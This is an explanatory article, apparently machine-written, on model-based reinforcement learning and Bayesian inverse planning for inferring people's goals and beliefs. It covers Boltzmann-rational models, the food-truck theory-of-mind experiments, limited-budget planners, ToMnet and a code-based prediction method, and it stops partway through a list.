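# Learning from People with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Reasoning

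## Planning with a model of the world, and working back from behaviour to goals

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program, the *agent*, uses a model of how its surroundings change when someone acts to plan how to collect as much reward as it can. When the surroundings include people, the agent can't directly observe much of what it needs to know, such as where a person is heading, what she believes, and which rules her neighbours expect her to keep, so it has to infer these things. To infer a person's goal, the agent can plan towards several candidate goals using the same model and compare the plans with what she did. Other things being equal, the goal whose plan fits best is the most likely explanation.

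People seem to reason about each other in much the same way. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, by Jara-Ettinger, reviews the idea that we predict what someone will do by simulating a planner with her beliefs and desires, and infer those beliefs and desires by running the simulation in reverse. The subject therefore belongs to cognitive science as much as to engineering, and the two fields share most of their vocabulary.

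### States, actions and rewards

A commuter leaves her house every morning to buy coffee. On her street, café A is five blocks west of her door and café B is five blocks east.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the corner she is standing on and whether each café is open. Her *actions* are to walk one block west, walk one block east, or go into a café. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, written P(s′|s,a). Walking west nearly always takes her one corner further west, but roadworks occasionally turn her back. The *reward function* gives each outcome a number that represents how much she wants it, such as 10 for a coffee from the café she likes and −1 for every block she walks. A *discount*, a number γ between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of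 10 that is five steps away counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as always walking west.

The aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. To find it, an agent estimates the value of each action in each state, Q(s,a), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

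Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, averaged over the places where the action might lead. If the commuter wants coffee from A, and we ignore roadworks and discounting, a step west from her door is worth 10 − 5 = 5. A step east is worth 3, because she has to walk that block back.

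She can't see from her doorstep whether A is open. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) allows for this in its general definition, where the agent's observations may show only part of the state and its policy depends on its whole history of observations and actions.

### Trial and error, or a map

The commuter can learn good values by trial and error. She walks west some mornings and east on others, and keeps a running average of how each choice turned out. This is *model-free* reinforcement learning, which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares to habit formation. The values are stored in a look-up table, so using them takes almost no computation, but the table changes only after the learner has experienced the consequences.

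The other way is to learn the transitions and the rewards, and compute values from them. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* separates these two kinds of knowledge. For a driver, a transition might be that a left turn at the junction leads to Cedar Street, and the reward is how much the driver wants to be there. A learner that knows both can work out the value of a route it has never taken. Knowledge of the transitions is called a *world model*, an internal model of how the environment changes when someone acts, and reinforcement learning that plans with one is called *model-based*.

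The difference shows when café A shuts for maintenance, an example from *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, an article on eating habits. If the commuter hears the news at breakfast and plans, she removes café A from her map, recomputes, and either walks east or makes coffee at home. If she relies on her table of habits, west keeps its value of 5 until she walks there and finds the door locked. But planning takes a lot of computation, because it involves looking ahead through many possible sequences of actions.

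Zhu describes two main uses of learned world models today. An agent can try out candidate action sequences in the model just before it acts, or it can practise in the model for long stretches and so make fewer of its mistakes in the real world. Robotics researchers also use world models as simulators to evaluate policies, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned entirely from recordings of play, first by imitation and then by practice inside its world model.

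### Models that report their own uncertainty

A world model that returns a single prediction doesn't indicate when that prediction is a guess. A probabilistic model returns a spread of possible outcomes. Some of the spread comes from chance in the world, like the roadworks, and the rest comes from missing data, as with a side street the commuter has never walked down. More walks would reduce only the uncertainty from missing data, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty.

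Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, estimated a model's uncertainty from the disagreement among its five separate prediction networks. They trained the model on recorded data from a walking robot, gave it 32 time steps of true observations, and then let it run on its own predictions. Errors accumulated as each prediction became the input to the next. The model's estimate of randomness stayed low, but disagreement among the networks rose with the error, which made disagreement a usable sign of where not to trust the model.

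They then trained walking policies inside the model and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the networks' predictions disagreed. With a small penalty, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed badly on the real dynamics. The robot had unintended collisions or could not walk at all, because the policy had exploited errors in the model. With a large penalty, the policy stayed so close to familiar situations that it learned little. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) instead ends a simulated run once disagreement passes a threshold. Both methods can still fail, because networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake, and their predictions then agree.

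An agent that learns about people needs this kind of bookkeeping even more, because it may have to act after seeing only three or four steps of one person's walk.

### Bayes' rule

The arithmetic for updating under uncertainty is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h|e) = P(e|h) P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. P(e|h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

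Suppose the commuter is 90% sure that café A is open. From two blocks away, she sees its lights on 80% of the mornings when it's open and, because of the cleaners, on 10% of the mornings when it's closed. Today the window is dark. The weight for "open" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the weight for "closed" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability that the café is open drops to 0.18/0.27, or about 0.67, and she should probably keep walking.

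An agent can repeat this at every step. As Zhu explains, it first uses the transitions to predict how the state has changed, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. When there are too many possibilities to list, a *particle filter* approximates the posterior with a limited set of weighted hypotheses.

### From steps to goals

An observer watching the commuter from across the street can treat her possible goals as hypotheses and her steps as evidence. The observer also needs the likelihood of each step given each goal, such as the probability that she steps west if she wants coffee from A. Calculating this requires a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce her actions. A model of a perfect planner would be brittle because people sometimes turn back for their keys, and under that model a single step in the wrong direction would permanently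 rule out the true goal.

The usual choice is to treat the person as *Boltzmann-rational*: she takes better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Written out in full,

P(a|s,g) = exp(βQ_g(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s,b))

Q_g(s,a) is the value of action a in state s for someone with goal g, and the sum runs over every action b she could have taken. Every action is equally probable when β = 0, and the probability of the best action approaches 1 as β grows. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) treats β as the observer's confidence that the person acts optimally. The formula depends only on the product of β and the values, so doubling every reward and halving β would not change any prediction.

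*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the rule helped programs to learn from human demonstrations or to predict what people would do, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model. This is decent evidence that the rule roughly predicts human behaviour, but it falls well short of showing that a particular person's mistakes follow an exponential curve, and nobody can observe that person's β.

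With the rule in hand the posterior over goals follows in two moves. Suppose the observer has seen states s₁, s₂ and so on, and an action in each. The probability of a goal together with the whole walk is the prior for the goal, times the probability of the starting point, times, for each step, the probability of the action and the probability of the transition that followed:

P(g) P(s₁) ∏ P(a_t|s_t,g) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

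The starting point and the transitions don't depend on the goal. She lives where she lives, and roadworks are as likely to stop her on the way to A as on the way to anything else on that block. These factors are the same for every g, so they cancel when the observer normalises, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also points out. What remains is

P(g | walk) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(a_t|s_t,g)

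that is, the prior times the product of the action probabilities. The world model has not dropped out of the problem, though. The observer had to plan with it to get the values Q_g in the first place. The derivation also takes for granted that her goal stays the same throughout the walk, that her choice at each corner depends only on that goal and on where she is, and that she knows the street as well as the observer does.

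### Two cafés, and two opinions about the walker

Suppose the observer starts with no idea which café she prefers, so A and B each have probability 0.5. She takes a step west, which is worth 5 if she wants A and 3 if she wants B. A step east would have been worth 3 if she wants A and 5 if she wants B. The formula's denominator is therefore the same for both goals and cancels, so the odds of A against B are exp(5β)/exp(3β) = exp(2β).

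With β = 1, the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.88. A second step west multiplies the odds by the same factor, which brings them to exp(4), about 55 to 1, and the probability of A to 0.98.

At the second step, the sums in the denominators are no longer equal. A step west from the next corner is worth 6 under A and 2 under B, a gap of 4, but the ratio of the sums cancels a factor of exp(2), so the odds change by exp(2) rather than exp(4). The odds depend only on how a step compares with the alternatives at the same corner. Every step west is worth 1 more than the average of the two directions under A and 1 less under B, so the difference is always 2. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the likelihood with the full sum in the denominator for every action, and in general a program has to compute that sum.

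The figures so far rest on β = 1. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumed β | P(A) after one step west | After two steps | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

The walk is the same in every row. An observer who assumes the commuter is a daydreamer (β = 0.2) has to follow her to the door of café A to become as sure as the first observer was after one block. If she really is a daydreamer, the first observer is overconfident, because it assigns A a probability of 88% after one block but would be right about 60% of the time.

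An observer can relax the assumption by treating β as another unknown. If β = 1 and β = 0.2 have equal prior probability, then after two steps west the probability of A is 0.87, between the values in the two rows. Because she walked steadily west, the probability that β = 1 also rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If she had gone one block west and then one block back, it would have fallen to 0.30. The answer still depends on which values of β the observer considers and on the assumption that one β describes her at every corner.

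### Copying, and three kinds of inference

A much simpler way to learn from the commuter is to copy her. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy that gives high probability to the actions in a set of recordings. It needs no human model, so a wrong guess about β can't affect it, and it may be enough where the future resembles the recordings. Zhu describes how small errors lead a copy into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. It also has no means of doing better than the person it learned from. On the morning when A is closed, a copy of the commuter still walks five blocks west, and the recordings don't show what to do when it gets there.

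An agent that has inferred that she likes coffee and dislikes walking is better placed, because it can use the world model it already has to plan for a closed café or a town she has never visited. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they had to deal with many reward functions fitting the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. The two-café calculation is a small case of their method, with only two candidate reward functions. A realistic problem has infinitely many, so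 a program has to draw samples from the posterior.

What a person does depends on her beliefs as well as her goals. Suppose the observer knows that A is closed today and sees the commuter walking west anyway. If it assumes that she knows this too, it will conclude that she wants something other than coffee, but if it lets her beliefs vary, it can also consider that she hasn't heard. Each hypothesis then pairs a goal with a belief, and the observer computes the value of each step as if that belief were true. In its wider sense, *inverse planning* means inferring goals or beliefs by asking which of them would make a planner act as observed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that infers both goals and beliefs from how a person moves.

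Beliefs matter when learning from other people's choices. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, give the example of a friend walking to a restaurant, who is worth following only if she is hungry and knows a good place. They tested this with a treasure hunt in which a player had to find out which of several wizards held an amulet. The player could explore, or take a smaller penalty to watch another player who already knew. People needed 37.9 steps on average. A program that inferred the other player's goal, and weighed the penalty for watching against the penalty for exploring, needed 37.2. A program that weighed the same penalties but assumed that the other player always shared its goal needed 44.2. The gap between the two programs is partly due to the design, because the players had different goals in half of the set-ups.

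A *norm* is a rule, shared in a community, that classes behaviour as permitted or not. Suppose the commuter walks round a lawn, although the path across it would be shorter. If she is the only person who does this, she might just dislike wet grass. If everyone in the street makes the same detour, whatever their errand, a shared rule becomes the better explanation. A *sanction* (a visible response of disapproval or punishment), such as somebody shouting at a stranger who cuts across, is even stronger evidence. To infer the norm, the observer has to explain the behaviour of many people at once, each with their own goal, and so multiplies action probabilities over people as well as over steps.

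## Inferring goals and beliefs from the path a person takes

Psychologists test inverse planning by showing people someone's path, asking what the walker wants, and comparing the answers with a model's. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) did this with 16 participants and 99 short animations of a dot crossing a simple maze. Participants were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused before the dot reached its goal, and participants then rated how likely each goal was.

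Every maze contained a wall, which in some cases had a gap. When the dot went round a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely to be the goal, because the shortest paths to both ran the same way. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, they thought B was less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone straight through. The dot made the same movements in both mazes, but the gap changed the alternatives available to it. The odds in the two-café calculation also depend on the alternatives.

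The model that best fitted these judgements allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only by treating the dot's movements as more random. The dot could see everything in all these mazes, so there was no need to infer its beliefs.

### A student looks for lunch

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum added beliefs in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), using a story about food trucks, and Baker and colleagues extended the work in 2017. In their approach, called Bayesian theory of mind, the observer treats a person's beliefs and desires as hidden causes of her actions and infers them together with Bayes' rule.

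A hungry student leaves her office. Three food trucks sometimes visit the campus, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. She can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. She walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

People who watched this judged that she liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that she had probably set out expecting to find the Mexican truck. That truck isn't in the scene, so an observer who counts only visible objects as possible goals can't reach this answer.

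### The joint inference, step by step

The model makes three assumptions about the student. She sees whatever is in her line of sight. She updates her beliefs on what she sees, using Bayes' rule. And she plans with the beliefs she has at the time, at a small cost per step, choosing her actions by the Boltzmann-rational rule. The technical name for a planning problem in which the planner sees only part of the state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. For a single action, the observer's posterior is

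P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The percept is what she can see from where she stands. The observer repeats the calculation at every step of her walk, letting her beliefs change but keeping her desires fixed.

In an example with invented numbers, her favourite meal is worth 20, her second choice 10 and her third 0, and each step subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 2 steps from her office. The corner from which she can see the far spot is 6 steps from her office, past the Korean truck. From that corner, the far spot is 2 steps further and the Korean truck is 4 steps back.

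She could rank the three trucks in six ways. She could also expect the far spot to hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Suppose she gives the option she expects a probability of 80% and each of the other two 10%. The observer starts with 6 × 3 = 18 possible pairs of a ranking and an expectation.

In one pair of preferences and beliefs, she ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expects to find the Mexican one round the corner. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Looking round the corner first is worth 20 − 8 = 12 if the Mexican truck is there. If it isn't, she comes back for Korean food after 10 steps, which is worth 10 − 10 = 0. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the Mexican truck is there, so looking is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 on average, and she goes to look. If she has the same tastes but expects an empty spot, she gives the Mexican truck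 only a 10% chance. Looking is then worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so she goes straight to the Korean truck.

Repeating the calculation for all 18 pairs leaves six in which it makes sense to walk past the Korean truck, namely those in which she expects a truck she likes better. At this point her favourite is equally likely to be Lebanese or Mexican. Then she reaches the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and turns round. In five of the six pairs she prefers Lebanese food to Korean, so she would have stayed to eat. In the only remaining pair, she ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expected the Mexican one. The observer can therefore infer from her turn at the corner what she believed before she set out, even though by then she knows that the belief was false.

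If she planned perfectly, the other 17 pairs would be impossible. Under the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1, equal priors, and the walk reduced to these two decisions, the one pair left has a posterior probability of 0.995. Most of the remaining probability goes to pairs in which she walked past the Korean truck by mistake. The 2011 version of the model makes the same kind of inference on a finer scale. It allows seven levels of reward for each truck, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 possible sets of desires, and combines them with a similar grid of initial beliefs.

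### How closely the model matched people

The main experiment had 78 scenarios, which varied the buildings, the starting point, the path, and whether a second truck was present. Seventeen people from a participant pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part, and the researchers dropped one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and what she had first expected to find in the far spot.

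The 2011 analysis covered 54 completed walks, and the model's output correlated with the average human rating at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The 2017 analysis covered 73 scenarios, and the correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Both papers describe the same design and mix of participants, so they appear to analyse the same data, and their agreement is not a replication.

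Baker and colleagues ran a second experiment online and analysed data from 176 people. This time, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the walker's path. The walker preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese one and liked the Colombian one least. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he looked into the north hall, went on to the west hall, then returned to eat in the north without checking the east. The east therefore could not have held anything he liked better. This path makes sense only if the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west but closed, which puts the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

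The researchers also tried three simpler models. The first assumes that the walker already knows where everything is, and the second assumes that walking takes no effort. The third, which has no model of a mind, turns movement towards a truck directly into ratings, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings on scenarios that the researchers did not use to set the model's parameters.

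| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden food carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model does well in all three columns, although the movement cues did about as well on beliefs (0.77 against 0.78). Baker and colleagues point out that most of the cue model's outputs fell into two clusters, so it separated high ratings from low ones but captured little of the variation within each group. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, whereas the full model applied the same principles to both.

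The 0.91 correlation for desires also overstates how well the model predicts people's ratings of individual scenarios. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "looks and comes back". Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with people's ratings of desire (0.07). The model predicts the differences between types well, and small differences in layout within a type had little effect on what people thought the student wanted. Those small differences did affect what people thought the student believed, and the model captured some of that effect (0.28).

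These correlations support the claim that when people explain a stranger's path, their answers resemble those of a program that inverts a rational planner. They do not measure whether people read the walker correctly, because the walkers were animations with no real preferences, whose paths the researchers had put together from a list of options. Baker (2012) states explicitly in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that the theory does not require people to plan rationally, only that others tacitly expect them to.

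The expectation may often be right for walking to lunch, where the drawbacks of each route are obvious and people have had a lot of practice. But Baker and colleagues suggest that people may also apply it when others don't plan well, and so credit them with too much rationality. An assistant built on the same model would make the same mistake, and its users might not notice because they would interpret the behavior the same way.

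### When the walker plans badly

The model could not explain the student's path in five of the 78 food-truck scenarios. In these, she took the long way around a building to look at the far spot, although another route was shorter whatever she wanted or believed. These scenarios produced most of the largest gaps between the model's predictions and people's judgments in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

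Any observer that uses the Boltzmann rule will have trouble interpreting a person who plans only a few steps ahead. The rule describes someone who knows the true long-run value of every action but sometimes slips when she acts. A short-sighted planner may instead walk steadily and purposefully into a dead end because she didn't foresee it. Under the Boltzmann rule, her path looks like a long run of separate, improbable slips, so the observer will tend to infer some other goal that makes the same steps look sensible.

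*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which a player has to fetch one of three coloured gems from a maze. Locked doors block the way, and each key can be used only once. In one example, the player wants the blue gem. He picks up a key, ignores two more at the bottom of the maze, and uses his only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, which leaves him unable to reach any gem.

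An observer using the Boltzmann rule inferred that the person wanted the red gem, which was quicker to reach, and kept that conclusion after he was trapped. A plan recognition method, which compares the observed path with the best possible plan for each goal, did no better. It assumes that every goal can still be reached, and when none could, it went back to giving all three gems the same probability. Most people would presumably say that he wanted the blue gem and hadn't thought it through.

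### A planner with a limited search budget

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the player's mistakes as a result of limited planning. The player in their model does not know the value of every action. He searches for a plan, stops after a while, follows what he has found as far as it goes, and then searches again.

The length of each search is random. The model draws a budget, the number of states the player will examine, from a negative binomial distribution, which makes very long searches rare. With the settings in the main tests the average budget was 38 states. The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that always examines the most promising state next. Here the player examines state s with probability

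P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s,g)/γ)

where f(s,g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is (it has nothing to do with the discount written with the same letter). When the budget is gone, the player adopts the path to the last state he selected, even if it stops far short of the goal. He follows this partial plan to its end, or until something happens that the plan did not allow for, and then he searches again.

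If the rough estimate of distance ignores locked doors, a state just beyond the first door looks promising because it is closer to the blue gem. A player with a small budget can easily adopt a plan that ends there, so someone who wants the blue gem is quite likely to use up the only key.

To infer the goal, an observer has to consider every partial plan that the player might have had in mind, which is far too many to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, and call the whole procedure *sequential inverse plan search*. It works as follows:

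1. Draw a set of hypotheses. Each consists of a goal and, to begin with, an empty plan. The main tests used ten hypotheses per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, move every hypothesis forward one step. If its plan already covers this step, follow the plan. If not, run the noisy search with a new budget and add the result to the plan.
3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation, given the state that the hypothesis predicted.
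4. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, copy those and drop most of the others.
5. After that, propose changes to the surviving hypotheses. A change may be a different goal close to the player's present position, or a new plan from the point where the predicted path left the real one. A standard acceptance test (Metropolis–Hastings) decides which changes to keep.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain it. Most of the reduction in computation comes from the second step. An observer using the Boltzmann rule must calculate the value of every action for every goal before it can interpret anything, whereas this observer plans only as far ahead as the hypothetical player does. The fifth step lets the observer return to a goal it dropped too early. The dead-end games required this step, but it was hard to tune and was left out of the tests of accuracy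 and speed.

### Accuracy and speed

The tests covered four domains. In the first, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. The second is the game with the gems. In the third, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In the fourth, an intruder carries out one of 20 combinations of attacks on a set of computer servers. The number of possible states ranges from 125 for the taxi to about 10³⁰ for the servers.

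The main baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann rule. All the domains except the taxi have too many states for an exact calculation, so this program sampled states at random and estimated their values. A second version had an unfair advantage because it was given the test walks beforehand and sampled only states that occur in them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first given three quarters of a walk, and its average computing time per step.

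| Domain | Limited-budget planner | Boltzmann rule | Boltzmann rule, walks known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Words (5 goals) | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the gem game and on the servers, the ordinary Boltzmann program did no better than guessing, mainly because its value estimates had not converged. They had not converged even after about 55 minutes of preparation for a gem problem, compared with 3 seconds for the limited-budget planner. The version with the unfair advantage shows that the Boltzmann rule itself can pick out the right goal in most of these walks once the planning problem is solved for it. But that version became confident more slowly than the limited-budget planner. Halfway through a walk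 on the servers, it typically gave the true goal a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the limited-budget planner.

The plan-recognition method was more accurate than either by the three-quarter mark. It ranked the true goal first every time, except in the inefficient gem walks, where it did so 83% of the time. But it had to compute a new optimal plan for every goal at every step, which took up to 30 times as much computation. The argument for the limited-budget planner therefore depends on its speed and on walks that end in failure, and most of the test domains don't contain irreversible failures.

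The accuracy figures may also be a little high, because the inefficient walks in these tests came from the same limited-budget planner, with the same settings, that the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore repeated the gem and word tests with other kinds of walkers. Accuracy was 58% for gems and 82% for words when the walkers followed the Boltzmann rule. It fell to 43% for word-builders that estimated the distance to the goal very crudely, partly because their behaviour was close to random.

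The most useful of these tests used real people. Five pilot participants each attempted 30 tasks in which they tried to reach an assigned goal. The program ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem tasks and 73% of the word tasks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The researchers knew each person's goal and could check the program's answer against it, which they could not do in the food-truck experiments. However, five people is a very small sample, and they were pursuing goals they had just been given.

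### Agreement with people, and the list of goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with human observers by showing ten gem walks, six of them inefficient or failed, to another small pilot group (eight people according to the main text, five according to the supplement). The program's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge of the walks.

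One walk shows the reason for the difference. The player collects a key, passes a second one, and later turns back for it. People first thought he wanted the yellow gem, but switched to the blue gem when he turned back, and the limited-budget program switched at about the same time. The Boltzmann observer kept giving the yellow gem a high probability, because under its rule a player may well undo his last few steps by accident. In the limited-budget program, the randomness is in the planning, so turning back means the player has made a new plan, which is much stronger evidence that he wants the blue gem.

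In all these tests the program had the full list of possible goals from the start, whether three gems, five words or 20 attacks, as did the food-truck model with its three trucks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals aren't limited in this way. If a player only wanted to collect keys, the program would still infer that he wanted one of the gems. Watching him for longer would not help, because the program can't assign any probability to a goal that isn't on its list. The limited planning budget is also an assumption. Someone who uses his only key on the first door may want the blue gem and plan badly, or he may just enjoy opening doors, and in general we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

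In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer a goal from even less evidence, a single picture of someone partway through a task. Because the picture shows no actions, the program has to consider where the person came from as well as where she is going. Earlier researchers simulated whole journeys and kept those that passed through the observed spot, which took over 300,000 simulations per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues start at the observed spot and trace paths backwards, much as graphics software traces rays of light back from the camera. With this method, ten samples per goal gave results of similar quality, and the program's answers matched human judgements in three studies, one of which reused the game with the keys and gems. A person might conceivably consider ten possibilities at a glance, so the method is also a more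 plausible account of how people make these inferences.

### Deciding when to watch someone else

So far the observer has only watched. But watching takes time, so for an agent with its own goals, it is worthwhile only if the other person is about to reveal something useful. Ying and colleagues built the choice of whether to watch into their treasure hunt for a wizard's amulet.

Their program first infers the other player's likely goals from his steps so far, by inverse planning. It then simulates what he would do next under each goal, and what it would learn from seeing that. The value of watching is

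U(watch) = Σ P(g) max [−T × c − cost of own plan afterwards]

The sum is over the other player's possible goals g, and the maximum is over the number of steps T the program might watch, with a penalty of c per step. The full version also averages over the other player's possible beliefs. The program watches only if the value of watching is higher than the value of exploring alone, and it repeats this comparison after every step.

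The researchers recruited 222 people and excluded 16 whose final score was below zero. Across 54 versions of the game, the number of steps people spent watching correlated with the program's at 0.83. The correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.8, so the program predicted the average player about as well as one half of the players predicted the other.

How long participants watched the other player depended on the map. On one map, his right turn at the third step showed which wizard he was heading for, and participants stopped watching after 2.9 steps on average. With two more wizards on the same map, the turn no longer showed which one he was heading for, and they watched for 7 steps. On another map they stopped after about 4 steps, as soon as it was clear that he was going for a treasure that would give them no information about their own amulet. When the candidate wizards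 were close by and the other player was far away, most people didn't watch at all. The program behaved similarly on each map, although people tended to watch a step or two longer. The paper suggests that people were allowing for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake.

Players lose points for both watching and walking, so a player who misreads the other's goal wastes steps and scores lower. The experiment therefore tests how useful a program's judgements are, as well as whether they resemble human ones. There was only one other player, a computer-controlled one that everybody knew was an expert. This made the program's task easier, because neither people nor the program had to work out whom to trust. The researchers propose studying more players and uncertain expertise next, since people outside the laboratory usually have to choose among several others who may know no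 more than they do.

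## Predicting people with short programs instead of a planner

The observers described so far explain behaviour by simulating a planner with a goal and comparing its actions with what the person did. But people do many everyday things without planning them. In *When Other People Feel Like “Robots”*, the psychologists Ullman and Bass give the example of a barista who takes your order and asks if you would like milk. You probably don't wonder which beliefs and desires led to the question, because it is part of the coffee-shop *script*, the routine you are both following. They also ran studies with 4,528 participants on how people detect automatic behaviour in others, and argue in *The detection of automatic behavior in other people* (2024) that research on theory of mind has largely neglected this question.

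*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machines. A robot at a pedestrian crossing needs to know that a woman on the kerb will wait for the green light and then walk, but not where she is going. A few lines of code can express that behaviour. The paper's method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), infers a short program from a person's actions and runs it to predict the next ones.

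### Learning to predict from many examples

Researchers had already tried to predict behaviour without a hand-made planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet on the behaviour of many simulated agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network summarises an agent's character in a few numbers, based on its past episodes. A second part summarises its steps in the current episode, and a third combines both summaries with the present situation to predict what the agent will do next. During training, the network's weights encode what the agents have in common, which works like a prior, and the summary of one agent's behaviour then works like a posterior.

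The simplest test of ToMnet used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose among five moves at random, with fixed probabilities that differed from agent to agent. In one population, nearly every agent strongly favoured a single move. If such an agent steps left once, the probability that it will step left again is about 96% by Bayes' rule. In a more erratic population, the same observation raises the probability only from 20% to 25%. ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian probabilities for the population it was trained on, though Bayes' rule was not programmed into it.

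In later experiments, ToMnet inferred the goals of agents that planned. It also learned that agents with a limited view can act on false beliefs. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the Sally–Anne task, in which Anne moves a toy while Sally is away and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a successor to this design, ToMnet+, that predicted which target an agent would head for with over 80% accuracy, and *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a similar network to model teammates. This approach makes predictions quickly because most of the computation happens during training. But it needs a lot of recorded behaviour, and the quality of its prior depends on how closely the training agents resemble the ones it later has to predict. Rabinowitz and colleagues used only simulated agents and left the comparison with human judgements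 to future work.

### Writing the script as code

ROTE gets its prior knowledge from a language model that has already read a great deal of code and text about human routines. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the language model the actions observed so far and ask it for a short Python program that would produce them. Repeat this until there are 30 candidates. The instructions tell the model to assume that the person switches between a few internal states by fixed rules, even if this isn't true. Someone who paces a corridor, for example, has two states, walking left and walking right, and switches at each wall.
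2. Give each program a prior, which is the probability that the language model assigned to its text. Every extra word lowers this probability, so long programs tend to start at a disadvantage.
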